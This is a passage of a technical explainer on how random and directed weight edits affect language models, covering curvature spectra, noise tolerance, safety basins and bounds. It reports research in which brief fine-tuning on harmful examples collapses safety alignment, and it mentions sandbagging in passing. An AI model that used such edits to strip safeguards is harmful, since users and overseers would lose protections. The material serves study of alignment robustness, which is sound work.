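The average is over the chosen inputs $x$ and the outputs $v$ that the model would produce for them. The formula has no term linear in $\delta$ because KL divergence is zero when there is no edit and is never negative, so its slope at $\delta = 0$ is zero in every direction.

$F$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space whose effects on the divergence add up independently. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how sensitive the model is to edits in that direction. If an edit moves the weights by $c_i$ along direction $i$, the divergence is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with eigenvalues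 near zero are called flat. Since the average covers only the chosen inputs, a direction that is flat on maths questions may be stiff on requests for legal advice.

To apply the formula to the two-weight network, suppose that its output is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the input is 1. The KL divergence is then half the square of the change in output. The output responds to $a$ at a rate of 0.1 and to $b$ at a rate of 10, which gives

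$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues of 100.01 and 0. The stiff direction is almost entirely a change in $b$. The flat one raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by a hundredth as much.

| Edit | Length | KL from the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to 10.1, $b$ to 0.099 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.000000005 |
| $b$ to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ to 20, $b$ to 0.05 | 10 | 0.125 | 0 |
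| $a$ to 20, $b$ to 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula works well for the two edits of length 0.1, whose true effects differ by a factor of a hundred million. It fails for the two edits of length 10, overestimating the effect of one and underestimating the effect of the other. The weights that leave the output unchanged lie on the curve where $a$ times $b$ equals 1, but the formula treats that curve as a straight line. It therefore gives a positive divergence for the edit that stays on the curve. The edit that sets $b$ to zero stays on the straight line, so the formula gives zero divergence, even though the network now outputs zero for every input.

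### Random edits and the worst edit

A random edit of length $r$ in a model with $d$ weights spreads itself over all the directions. On average, each gets an equal share of the squared length, $r^2/d$. The worst possible edit of the same length lies entirely along the stiffest direction. Writing $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ for the sum of all the eigenvalues and $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest, the formula gives

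$$\text{average random edit: } \frac{r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2d} \qquad\qquad \text{worst edit: } \frac{r^2\,\lambda_{\max}}{2}$$

The worst edit has $d\,\lambda_{\max}/\mathrm{tr}(F)$ times the effect of an average edit of the same length. This factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the average eigenvalue. If a model has a billion weights and its largest eigenvalue makes up 1% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, the factor is $10^9 \times 0.01$, or ten million. Since the effect grows with the square of the edit's length, a random edit would have to be about 3,200 times as long as the worst one to change the outputs as much.

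Trying more random edits would not reveal the danger. In this example, the standard deviation of the divergence across random edits would be at most about 14% of the average, so even a thousand edits would produce similar divergences, all far below the worst case.

Experiments on language models show a similar contrast. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find in each of three models with seven or eight billion weights. To find that direction, they repeatedly adjusted an edit to do more damage while keeping its length fixed. Random edits below a certain size barely changed test scores, but even the smallest step they plotted along the most damaging direction destroyed the abilities they tested.

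Chen and colleagues also sampled random directions to estimate how many are safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the score on a set of harmful requests exactly unchanged in over 90% of directions. This helps predict the effect of accidental noise, but an attacker needs to find only one damaging direction. For instance, fine-tuning for ten steps on harmful examples produced a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while scores on maths, coding and general knowledge held up.

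Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to weight changes in the worst direction or its average sensitivity across directions, but not necessarily both equally. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours weights that can be changed slightly without much increase in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that the method reduces sharpness in the worst direction when it uses all the data at every step, but average sharpness when it uses one example at a time. A developer who reports that a model is in a flat region should therefore say whether they measured flatness in the worst direction or on average.

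### Sensitivity in real networks

The gap between random and worst-case edits depends on the *spectrum*, the set of all eigenvalues. Many researchers measure the spectrum of the Hessian instead of the Fisher information. The Hessian describes how the loss curves around the current weights, so it reflects errors on given data rather than changes in the outputs themselves. The two matrices are equal when a model fits its data perfectly.

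*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) estimates the Fisher spectrum of a network with about 270,000 weights that had learned to sort small images into ten classes with no errors on its training data. Only ten directions were stiff, the same as the number of classes. The other eigenvalues formed a long tail, with roughly equal numbers in each tenfold range and no obvious lower limit.

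This pattern emerged during training. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels could still memorize them all, but the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew as it learned. Flatness therefore depends partly on the task, and the large number of weights does not fully explain it.

Bauer and colleagues found a similar spread in a model of three groups of nerve cells that control a crab's feeding rhythm. The model has only 20 parameters, which set the numbers of different channels in the cells' membranes. The eigenvalues span a factor of about $10^{10}$, so some combinations of parameters can vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same effect on the rhythm. These flat directions usually mix several parameters, and being able to vary the mixture doesn't mean that any one component can be removed. A genetic network that guides early development in fruit flies also has flat directions,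 yet removing one of its genes does harm that adjusting the rest can't repair.

Larger image networks also have a few eigenvalues that are far larger than the rest. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight large eigenvalues, from 829 down to 20.5, for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The largest was about 62,000 times the median of the remaining eigenvalues, which was 0.0134. If the median were close to the average, the worst small edit would raise the loss about 62,000 times as much as a typical random edit of the same size. This estimate is rough because the calculation used 128 images and a few steps of an approximate method, and the smallest values were noisy.

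The measurements for language models are less complete. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the eigenvalues fell off at least as fast as a power law in a seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on maths. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers varied only 128 numbers per matrix and ignored interactions between layers.

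Because of those interactions, adding up the separate effects of changes to each layer can give a badly wrong answer for an edit that changes them all. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) accounted for the interactions without building the Hessian. They moved a model slightly in one direction, then in the opposite one, and calculated the curvature from the difference between the two gradients (a gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight). They compared this result with an estimate that treated each layer separately. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, the estimate's average error was 94% of the true value. In a coding model with 1.3 billion, it was 121%, and the estimated and true results pointed in almost unrelated directions.

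Granziol and Juarev also found isolated large eigenvalues in a small language model with 160 million weights. These stood out only at intermediate test step lengths, because rounding errors dominated when the step was too short and the curvature was blurred when it was too long. In OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion weights, some eigenvalues were very large and negative, meaning that the loss curves downwards in those directions. The model was therefore not at a minimum of the loss on the test text, although many curvature formulas assume that it is. This estimate used just ten steps of the method and passages of 64 tokens, so it is only rough.

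Researchers are still studying why trained networks have a few stiff directions and many flat ones. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces the pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the network in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal or zero. Moving away from that version breaks the symmetry and splits these eigenvalues into the observed clusters.

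The stiff directions matter for directed edits because training tends to move the weights along them. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the training gradients lay largely along the directions with the biggest eigenvalues. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so the formula, which assumes a random edit, describes it poorly. None of these measurements gives the ratio of the largest to the average Fisher eigenvalue for a large language model, so the factor of ten million remains an illustration.

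### How far curvature can guarantee safety

If the largest eigenvalue limits the damage that a small edit can do, it also suggests a distance within which every edit is safe. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, derive such a radius from the Hessian of an alignment loss, which is high when a model favours unsafe answers over safe ones. If $L$ is the current loss and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable value, the radius is

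$$r_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{\frac{2(\tau - L)}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

The derivation assumes that the slope of the loss is zero in every direction at the model's current weights, so only curvature matters, and that the curvature stays constant over the whole distance. Under those assumptions, reducing the largest eigenvalue to a quarter of its value doubles the safe radius.

The same reasoning applies to KL divergence in the two-weight network. With a limit of 0.02 nats and a largest eigenvalue of about 100, the radius is 0.02. Raising $b$ by 0.02 changes the output from 1 to 1.2 and produces a divergence of exactly 0.02, the limit. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is now 2 and the radius is 0.14, seven times as long. The guarantee fails slightly at that distance, since raising both weights to 1.1 produces an output of 1.21 and a divergence of 0.022.

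The radius thus depends on how the weights represent a function, as well as on the function itself. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a simple ReLU network, rescaling the weights can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing any output. A developer can compute a small valid radius for one model and a much larger one for another model with identical outputs.

Rescaling can still make later edits more disruptive. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the researchers rescaled a layer during training, which didn't change the network's function but produced very large gradients. The next training steps could then move the network out of its "neutral space", the set of weights with the same function. Similarly, a mutation can use up a protein's spare stability without stopping it from working, which makes later mutations more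 disruptive.

A developer may also want to protect only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely they matched a direction inside the model that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Damaging the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in alignment loss, while damaging the same number of random neurons contributed much less. They therefore trained models to be less sensitive to changes in the top 1% of neurons, which made the models safer under unfamiliar prompts and noisy training data. A radius calculated for those neurons covers only edits to them, and only the kinds of request that the loss includes.

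Chen and colleagues use a model's tolerance of random noise to bound the damage from any edit. Their bound applies to a smoothed model, which is usually made by averaging the model's score over random noise in the weights. When the noise follows a bell curve, the length of an edit limits how much it can change this average. With noise of 0.01 per weight, an edit with a total length of 0.01 can change an average score on a 0-to-1 scale by up to 0.38. In a model with seven billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about 840. Tolerance of long random edits therefore guarantees little about a directed edit unless that edit is extremely short.

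### A bound that follows the layers

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, derived a bound that does not require the edit to be tiny. They begin with the same two-weight function. If an edit changes $a$ by a fraction $p$ of its size and $b$ by a fraction $q$, whether up or down, the output changes by a fraction of at most

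$$(1+p)(1+q) - 1$$

Doubling $b$ gives a bound of 100%, which equals the actual change in the output. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ gives a bound of 200%, although the output doesn't change. The bound depends only on the sizes of the changes to $a$ and $b$, so it doesn't account for them cancelling out.

Their theorem extends this to a network with $L$ layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix $W_k$ and then applies a simple function. That function can be a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative numbers, but strictly speaking not an ordinary rectifier, which turns them into zero. The theorem limits the relative change in output to

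$$C^{L}\,\bigl[(1+p_1)(1+p_2)\cdots(1+p_L) - 1\bigr], \qquad C = \frac{\kappa^2 \beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $p_k$ is the length of the change to $W_k$ divided by the length of $W_k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest factors by which the simple function scales its input. The number $\kappa$ is the largest allowed ratio between the most and the least that any one matrix stretches an input. This limit applies to the original matrices, the edited matrices and the changes.

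In the best case, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and $\kappa$ is 1, so the factor in front disappears. If an edit then changes every layer by 1%, the limit on the change in output is 10% after ten layers and 49% after 40. After 80 layers it is $1.01^{80} - 1$, or about 122%, which is enough to replace the output entirely. To keep the limit at 10% over 80 layers, the edit could change each layer by no more than 0.12%.

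With less ideal matrices, the bound quickly becomes useless. If $\kappa$ is 1.1, the factor in front is about four million for 80 layers, and the bound for the same 1% edit is about five million times the original output. The theorem does not cover low-rank adapters, because a low-rank change has no effect on some inputs, which makes its $\kappa$ infinite.

Small changes can compound across a model's layers. In a chain of 80 multiplications, raising every factor by 1% increases the output by 122%. If each factor instead goes up or down by 1% at random, the output typically changes by about 9%, because most of the changes cancel. Both edits change every factor by the same amount, but in the first, all the changes push the output in the same direction.

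Bernstein and colleagues looked for compounding in trained networks of two and 16 layers that classify handwritten digits. They paused training at ten points, changed every layer by the same fraction of its length along the gradient, and measured the loss. In the deeper network, the loss and its gradient changed roughly exponentially with the size of the edit, much faster than a formula based on squared length allows. The effect was far milder in the shallow network. A local measurement of sensitivity can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a larger edit, especially in a deep network.

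Unlike these networks, language models have skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that such connections make a deep network behave as if it had fewer layers, but their theorem does not cover them. For today's models, the theorem is more useful as evidence that small changes can accumulate across layers than as a practical way to guarantee that an edit will have a small effect.

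### Mutations scaled by sensitivity

Knowing which weights are sensitive also lets researchers design less disruptive edits. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to neuroevolution, which improves networks by randomly mutating their weights and keeping the versions that perform best. Neuroevolution had mostly worked on small networks. In a large network, changing a few weights at a time is slow, while changing them all at random usually breaks something.

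Lehman and colleagues recorded a network's inputs and outputs as it attempted a task, then calculated how much each output would respond to each weight. If $y_{ik}$ is output $k$ for recorded input $i$, and there are $I$ inputs, the sensitivity of a weight $w$ is

$$s_w = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{\partial y_{ik}}{\partial w}\right|\right)^2}$$

They then drew a random change for every weight and divided it by that weight's sensitivity. In the two-weight network with an input of 1, the sensitivities are 0.1 for $a$ and 10 for $b$. If the random draw is 0.01 for both, $a$ changes by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.001, and each change alters the output by 1%. Without scaling, the change in $b$ would have a hundred times the effect of the change in $a$.

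The calculation is slow because it handles every recorded input separately. A faster version adds up the responses before taking their size, but this can make a weight look harmless when it raises an output on some inputs and lowers it on others. Another version estimates how the overall change in outputs curves along the chosen random direction. A simpler approach keeps the random direction and only shortens or lengthens the edit until the outputs change by a set amount.

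The experiments compared these methods with ordinary mutation, running each one 20 or 30 times per task. In one task, a network with 16 hidden layers and 1,266 weights had to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Only the slow, exact version of sensitivity scaling succeeded in every run. The curvature version found solutions significantly faster than ordinary mutation, while the fast version did no better. Adjusting only the length of the edit did worse than the other methods, because controlling the size of a mutation was not enough when a few sensitive weights dominated its effect.

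The results changed when Lehman and colleagues evolved bigger networks for the same maze, with 32, 64 and 101 layers and up to about a million weights. In these networks, the fast version succeeded significantly more often than either ordinary mutation or the curvature version. All the methods did worse as the number of layers grew, and the researchers could not predict which version would suit a given task.

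The researchers tested the safety of mutations more directly on small networks that had solved the task of deciding whether a string of four binary digits contained an odd number of ones. They mutated each network 50 times with every method. Networks kept significantly more of their performance after sensitivity-scaled mutations, whichever method had originally produced the network. The scaling relies on a local estimate for each weight and on inputs recorded beforehand, so it can miss damage that comes from several weights changing together or that appears only in situations the network has not yet met.

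## What random weight changes do to a trained language model

Researchers can measure how well a language model tolerates random weight changes by adding random noise to its weights, testing the noisy copy, and repeating the process from the original weights with new noise. Such noise does far less harm than the most harmful edit of the same size, and some experiments have found that noisy copies often score higher than the original.

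### Noisy copies that beat the original

Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They defined *solution density* as the chance that a noisy copy beats the base model's score by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\bigr]$$

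Here $\theta$ is the list of base weights, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $s$ is the test score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The experiment used 500 noisy copies of each model, with $\sigma$ set to 0.005. The margin was zero, so copies that tied the base model's score counted towards the density. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the density rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that gained at least five points also rose with model size.

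If noise raised scores as often as it lowered them, at least half of the copies would match or beat the original. A zero-margin density of about 60% therefore shows mainly that the noise no longer harms the largest model on average. That is still remarkable, because noise of this size moves the model's 32 billion weights a total distance of about 900.

Using the same noise for every model may also explain part of the trend. Chen and colleagues found that the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 tolerates nearly twice as much noise as the 7-billion-weight version, and that the smallest version has no clear zone of tolerance. Noise that badly damages a small model may have little effect on a large one, which would raise the density even if the large model had no better versions of itself nearby.

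Gan and Isola also tested whether the same copies do well at everything. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks covering maths, programming, stories and chemistry, and measured disagreement between the rankings as one minus their average correlation. A score of 0 means the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 means a copy's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. Disagreement grew with model size, and they concluded that the copies are specialists that improve on some tasks and get worse on others. But luck would also produce unrelated rankings, so it matters whether a copy keeps its advantage on new questions.

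Gan and Isola then turned the finding into a training method. They made 5,000 copies of a model with noise between 0.001 and 0.003 added to the weights, scored each copy on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each test question by vote. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, this raised accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. Across tasks, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same computing power for training. It achieved almost nothing with untrained networks. Gan and Isola suggest that pretraining leaves a large model surrounded by so many task experts, which they call a "thicket", that random guessing can find them.

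A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the effect of random weight changes depends on how a network was trained. They trained small networks to continue curves, then added random noise to the weights of copies and tested them on a straight line. Noise barely affected the output of an untrained network. Copies of a network trained on many types of curve continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original network did. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

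### The same gains without changing any weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from noise and voting but questioned the explanation for them. They added noise only to small parts of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. On Countdown, noise in a single component of the model's first layer produced at least 85% of the gain from noise in the whole network.

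Dufour and colleagues next added random numbers to the model's output scores, leaving its weights unchanged. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For each copy of the model, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score. Each copy used the same numbers at every step of every answer, so it might always be slightly more likely to choose "so" and slightly less likely to choose "therefore". They selected the best 50 copies and combined their answers by vote, as before.

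They also tried plain voting, in which the unedited model answers each question 50 times, choosing tokens with some randomness, with no selection of the best copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured with Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 draws for both kinds of noise.

| Model and task | Original | Weight noise | Score bias | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
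| OLMo 3 7B, competition maths | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chemistry | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

Weight noise and score bias showed no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. For the stronger model, most of the gain comes from voting alone. The weaker model also benefits from selection, because its unfiltered answers are too often wrong.

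The chemistry result shows how a score can rise without any gain in skill. The task is to sort reactions into ten classes, and always naming the most common class scores exactly 31.9%. In Gan and Isola's own analysis of a three-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from correct answers that the original model had put in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions that the original model had got wrong, which they count as better reasoning. But voting among an unedited model's answers can also correct errors, and in Dufour and colleagues' tests of the same model, this voting scored 88.5% on GSM8K, compared with 87.9% for weight noise.

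Gan and Isola considered whether the noise might instead disrupt "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. They think this unlikely, because the method also improved a version of OLMo 3 whose training data and code are public and show no deliberate sandbagging.

### How weight noise reaches the output

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between weight noise and score bias with a first-order approximation. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the list of token scores for input $x$, then for small noise

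$$\ell_{\theta + \sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\,\epsilon$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1, and the matrix $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each score changes with each weight. Wherever the noise enters the network, its effect on the output is a term added to the scores.

Small biases matter only when the choice between tokens is close. For OLMo 3, Dufour and colleagues usually drew the biases from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Biases of this size reverse the order of two tokens 36% of the time when the leading token is ahead by 1, and about 0.02% of the time when it is ahead by 10. On this account, a random edit mostly changes which of several plausible continuations the model picks and adds no new knowledge or skill.

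To check the approximation, they found the places in a fixed text where noise changed the model's preferred token and counted how often the formula predicted the same replacement.

| Noise per weight | Changes the formula predicted |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The formula works well at 0.001, the noise level in most of Dufour and colleagues' experiments. It works poorly near 0.005, where Gan and Isola measured solution density, so it cannot explain most of the changes there. Even when the noise is small, weight noise differs from a fixed bias because the shift $J(x)\epsilon$ depends on the input. Weight noise could therefore help with maths while harming chemistry in ways that a fixed bias cannot, so similar accuracy does not prove that the two work by the same mechanism.

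The selected copies showed very little lasting expertise on new questions, which are a more direct test of the specialist theory. The best copy of OLMo 3 on Countdown beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on others. A sample of the top 50 copies averaged 69.7% on new questions, compared with 69.4% for unselected noisy copies and 67.7% for the original.

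This result covers one model and one task. Dufour and colleagues tested no language model above seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues show that the gains from voting are not good evidence of useful structure near the original weights, but they do not rule out such structure.

### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues moved the weights of safety-trained models in random directions and recorded how the models responded to harmful requests. They found a *safety basin*, a region around the original weights in which the model stays safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as collapsing abruptly once the weights leave this region.

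Chen and colleagues also looked for basins in other abilities. The table shows the coding score of the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as its weights move in one random direction.

| Noise per weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0015 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The score falls by 8 points over the first half of the distance and by 80 over the second. A developer who tested only small amounts of noise and drew a straight line through the results would badly misjudge where the model fails.

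How sharp the edge of a basin looks depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues marked each answer as right or wrong, while Peng and colleagues measured the probability of set answers. Chen and colleagues say this is why the models in Peng and colleagues' study declined more gradually. When they tested Qwen2.5 with a probability-based measure, its curve was smooth too. Within a basin, a model's score can therefore stay flat while the model steadily changes, much as yeast can grow normally with damaged Hsp90.

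Chen and colleagues also compared how noisy copies of a model worded their refusals when asked for a plan to hack a government database. They always took the most likely token, so only the weight noise could change the answer. The copies they show all refused, but in different words, and one offered cybersecurity advice instead. In these examples, the noise was neutral only if the phenotype is defined as refusal rather than as the exact text.

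The paper is less clear about the size of the safety basin. The refusals come from noise of 0.01, but the coding score had already reached zero at 0.006, and elsewhere Chen and colleagues give the basin's width as 0.003. Because these figures conflict, 0.003 is the safer one to use.

### Putting a number on the basin

Peng and colleagues also proposed a score for the size of a safety basin, called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed after the weights have moved a distance $\alpha$ in a random direction, then

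$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,\,a)}\bigl[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\bigr], \qquad S < S_{\max}$$

The maximum, $S_{\max}$, is 100%. The average covers many directions and distances up to $a$ on either side. A model that complied with 2% of harmful requests at every distance would score 98.

Bach and colleagues used VISAGE, with 100 random directions, to study the effect of harmless fine-tuning. They trained the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 examples from a set of ordinary instructions, choosing the examples in three ways. An example's gradient indicates how strongly training on it would change the weights.

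| Training examples | VISAGE | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Chosen at random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

All three runs used the same number of examples and the same settings, but the most harmful run raised the success rate of attacks by more than three times as much as the least harmful. The runs ranked in the same order on a model with eight billion weights. Fine-tuning thus left the models less safe and less tolerant of later noise.

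VISAGE has two limits as a safety measure. Bach and colleagues set the range $a$ separately for each model, so a model's scores can be compared before and after fine-tuning but not with another model's. Its average over random directions will also almost never include a rare direction in which safety collapses.

### Wide in some directions, narrow in others

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing a model's weights in particular directions. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of the same model without safety training. To find harmful directions, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, on between 10 and 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe under much larger weight changes along the alignment direction than along the harmful directions.

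Nearly every direction in the large space of possible weight changes is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and only some of these directions are harmful. Researchers found an average cosine of 0.0006 between the harmful directions and the alignment direction (a cosine of 0 means a right angle), and concluded that the danger lies at right angles to the alignment direction. But the random directions they tested had a cosine of only 0.0085, which is also within half a degree of a right angle, and models tolerate random noise well. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore does not make an edit dangerous.

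Adding a penalty during fine-tuning for moving the weights away from the alignment direction reduced unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% when 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, with no loss of accuracy on the task. Part of this benefit may come from making the edit smaller, since the penalty also discourages movement in general.

Chen and colleagues also found differences between ordinary fine-tuning runs. Moving Qwen2.5 towards its official long-context version affected safety much as random noise did. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions that differed more from the original training data. When they compared training on secure code with training on code with hidden security flaws, the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions, but the safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the flawed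 code.

### How large an edit the noise guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for smoothed models, whose scores are averages over random noise, also has a version that takes the starting score into account. If the smoothed model scores $p$ before an edit of length $r$, its score afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The edit moves the centre of the cloud of noisy models. If the old and new clouds overlap heavily, most of the models in one could also have come from the other, so the average score can't change much.

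Whether an edit stays within the range of random noise depends on how far the noise usually extends in the direction of the edit. In a model with seven billion weights, noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251, but its typical size in any single direction is just 0.003. An edit along one direction can therefore fall well outside the noise's usual range even when it is much shorter than 251.

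With noise of 0.003 and a starting score of 90%, the bound gives these minimum scores:

| Length of edit | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the limit of the guaranteed region, which is generous for a model that starts at 90%. They then measured how far real edits had moved Qwen2.5.

| Edit | Length |
|---|---|
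| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| All the training between the pretrained and chat versions | 26 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful examples | 0.071 |

The bound is correct, but even the shortest of these edits is seven times as long as it allows, so it covers none of the measured fine-tuning runs.

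The model tolerates a weight change of length 251 in typical random directions, but not in every direction. This makes it misleading for Chen and colleagues to describe common fine-tuning runs as lying within the basin because they are shorter than 251. The edit from harmful examples is about 3,500 times shorter than that, yet safety collapses quickly in its direction. The training that turned the pretrained model into a chat model moved the weights only a tenth as far as the noise did, but changed the model's behaviour far more.

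### Random noise as a guide to other edits

Chen and colleagues suggest that the damage from random noise could still serve as a practical upper limit on the harm from well-meant fine-tuning, because training that aims to improve a model should do less damage than random changes. They tested the idea on small language models with 127 million weights, trained in several ways. One method added noise to the weights throughout training, and another, a form of dropout, randomly scaled the network's internal values. The table shows the models' loss on the kind of text they were first trained on, where lower is better. The fine-tuning used other web text and moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did.

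| Training method | Original loss | After noise | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |
| Mild dropout | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 |

Training with weight noise made the model more resistant to both kinds of edit, which supports part of the idea. But in every row, fine-tuning did more damage than noise a hundred times as long, so the damage from noise is not an upper limit on the damage from other edits of the same length. Tolerance of noise also doesn't reliably predict tolerance of fine-tuning, since the dropout model withstood noise better than the ordinary model did but was damaged more by fine-tuning.

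Tests that change weights at random are more useful for studying small accidental errors in stored weights. They can also suggest how much rounding a model will tolerate, though testing the rounded model is more reliable.

Many random weight changes barely affect a model's behaviour, just as many mutations barely affect an organism. Single mutations vary more in their effects. In Hsp90, they range from harmless to as damaging as losing the protein, depending on the position. Random noise changes every weight at once, so its effect averages over billions of directions, and Chen and colleagues found that different draws of the same size gave nearly identical results. A noisy model is therefore more like a gene with many mutations than a gene with one. As the noise grows, the model's coding score falls slowly at first and then suddenly, much like the share of folded protein in the earlier example.

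Random changes also seem to improve models more often than organisms, in which beneficial mutations are rare. Some of that difference comes from counting ties as successes, and some from testing models on tasks where they have room to improve. Gan and Isola's network trained only on straight lines is closer to a well-adapted organism, and random weight changes could not improve it.

The largest difference is where the changes come from. An experiment with random mutations samples roughly the kind of change that occurs in nature, but few edits to a model are random. A developer who knows that 90% of random directions are safe therefore can't infer from this how likely the next fine-tuning run is to be safe.

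## Small chosen edits that change behaviour a great deal

Mutations arise by chance, so an effect that depends on one particular mutation may take many generations to appear. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on chance in this way, because the training software calculates the gradient (how fast the loss changes with each weight) and then adjusts all the weights at once in a direction that reduces the loss.

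Suppose training aims to change some quantity whose gradient is $g$, in a model with $d$ weights. A small edit of length $r$ changes that quantity by about

$$\text{along the gradient: } r\lVert g\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{in a typical random direction: } \frac{r\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In a model with seven billion weights, an edit along the gradient has about 84,000 times the effect of a typical random edit of the same size. The chance that a random direction comes within even 89 degrees of the gradient is less than one in $10^{400{,}000}$. Calculating the gradient takes only about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text.

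Natural selection can also search through variants. A population of billions of bacteria may contain almost every possible single-letter mutation, and an antibiotic then kills all but the resistant cells. Gan and Isola similarly make 5,000 noisy copies of a model and keep the best. But both approaches have to produce a variant before its effect can be measured, while one gradient calculation estimates the effect of slightly changing each weight.

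The rarity of large-effect changes is therefore little reassurance about fine-tuning. Even training for a harmless purpose can move the weights in a harmful direction. Bach and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions made models less safe.

### One weight out of billions

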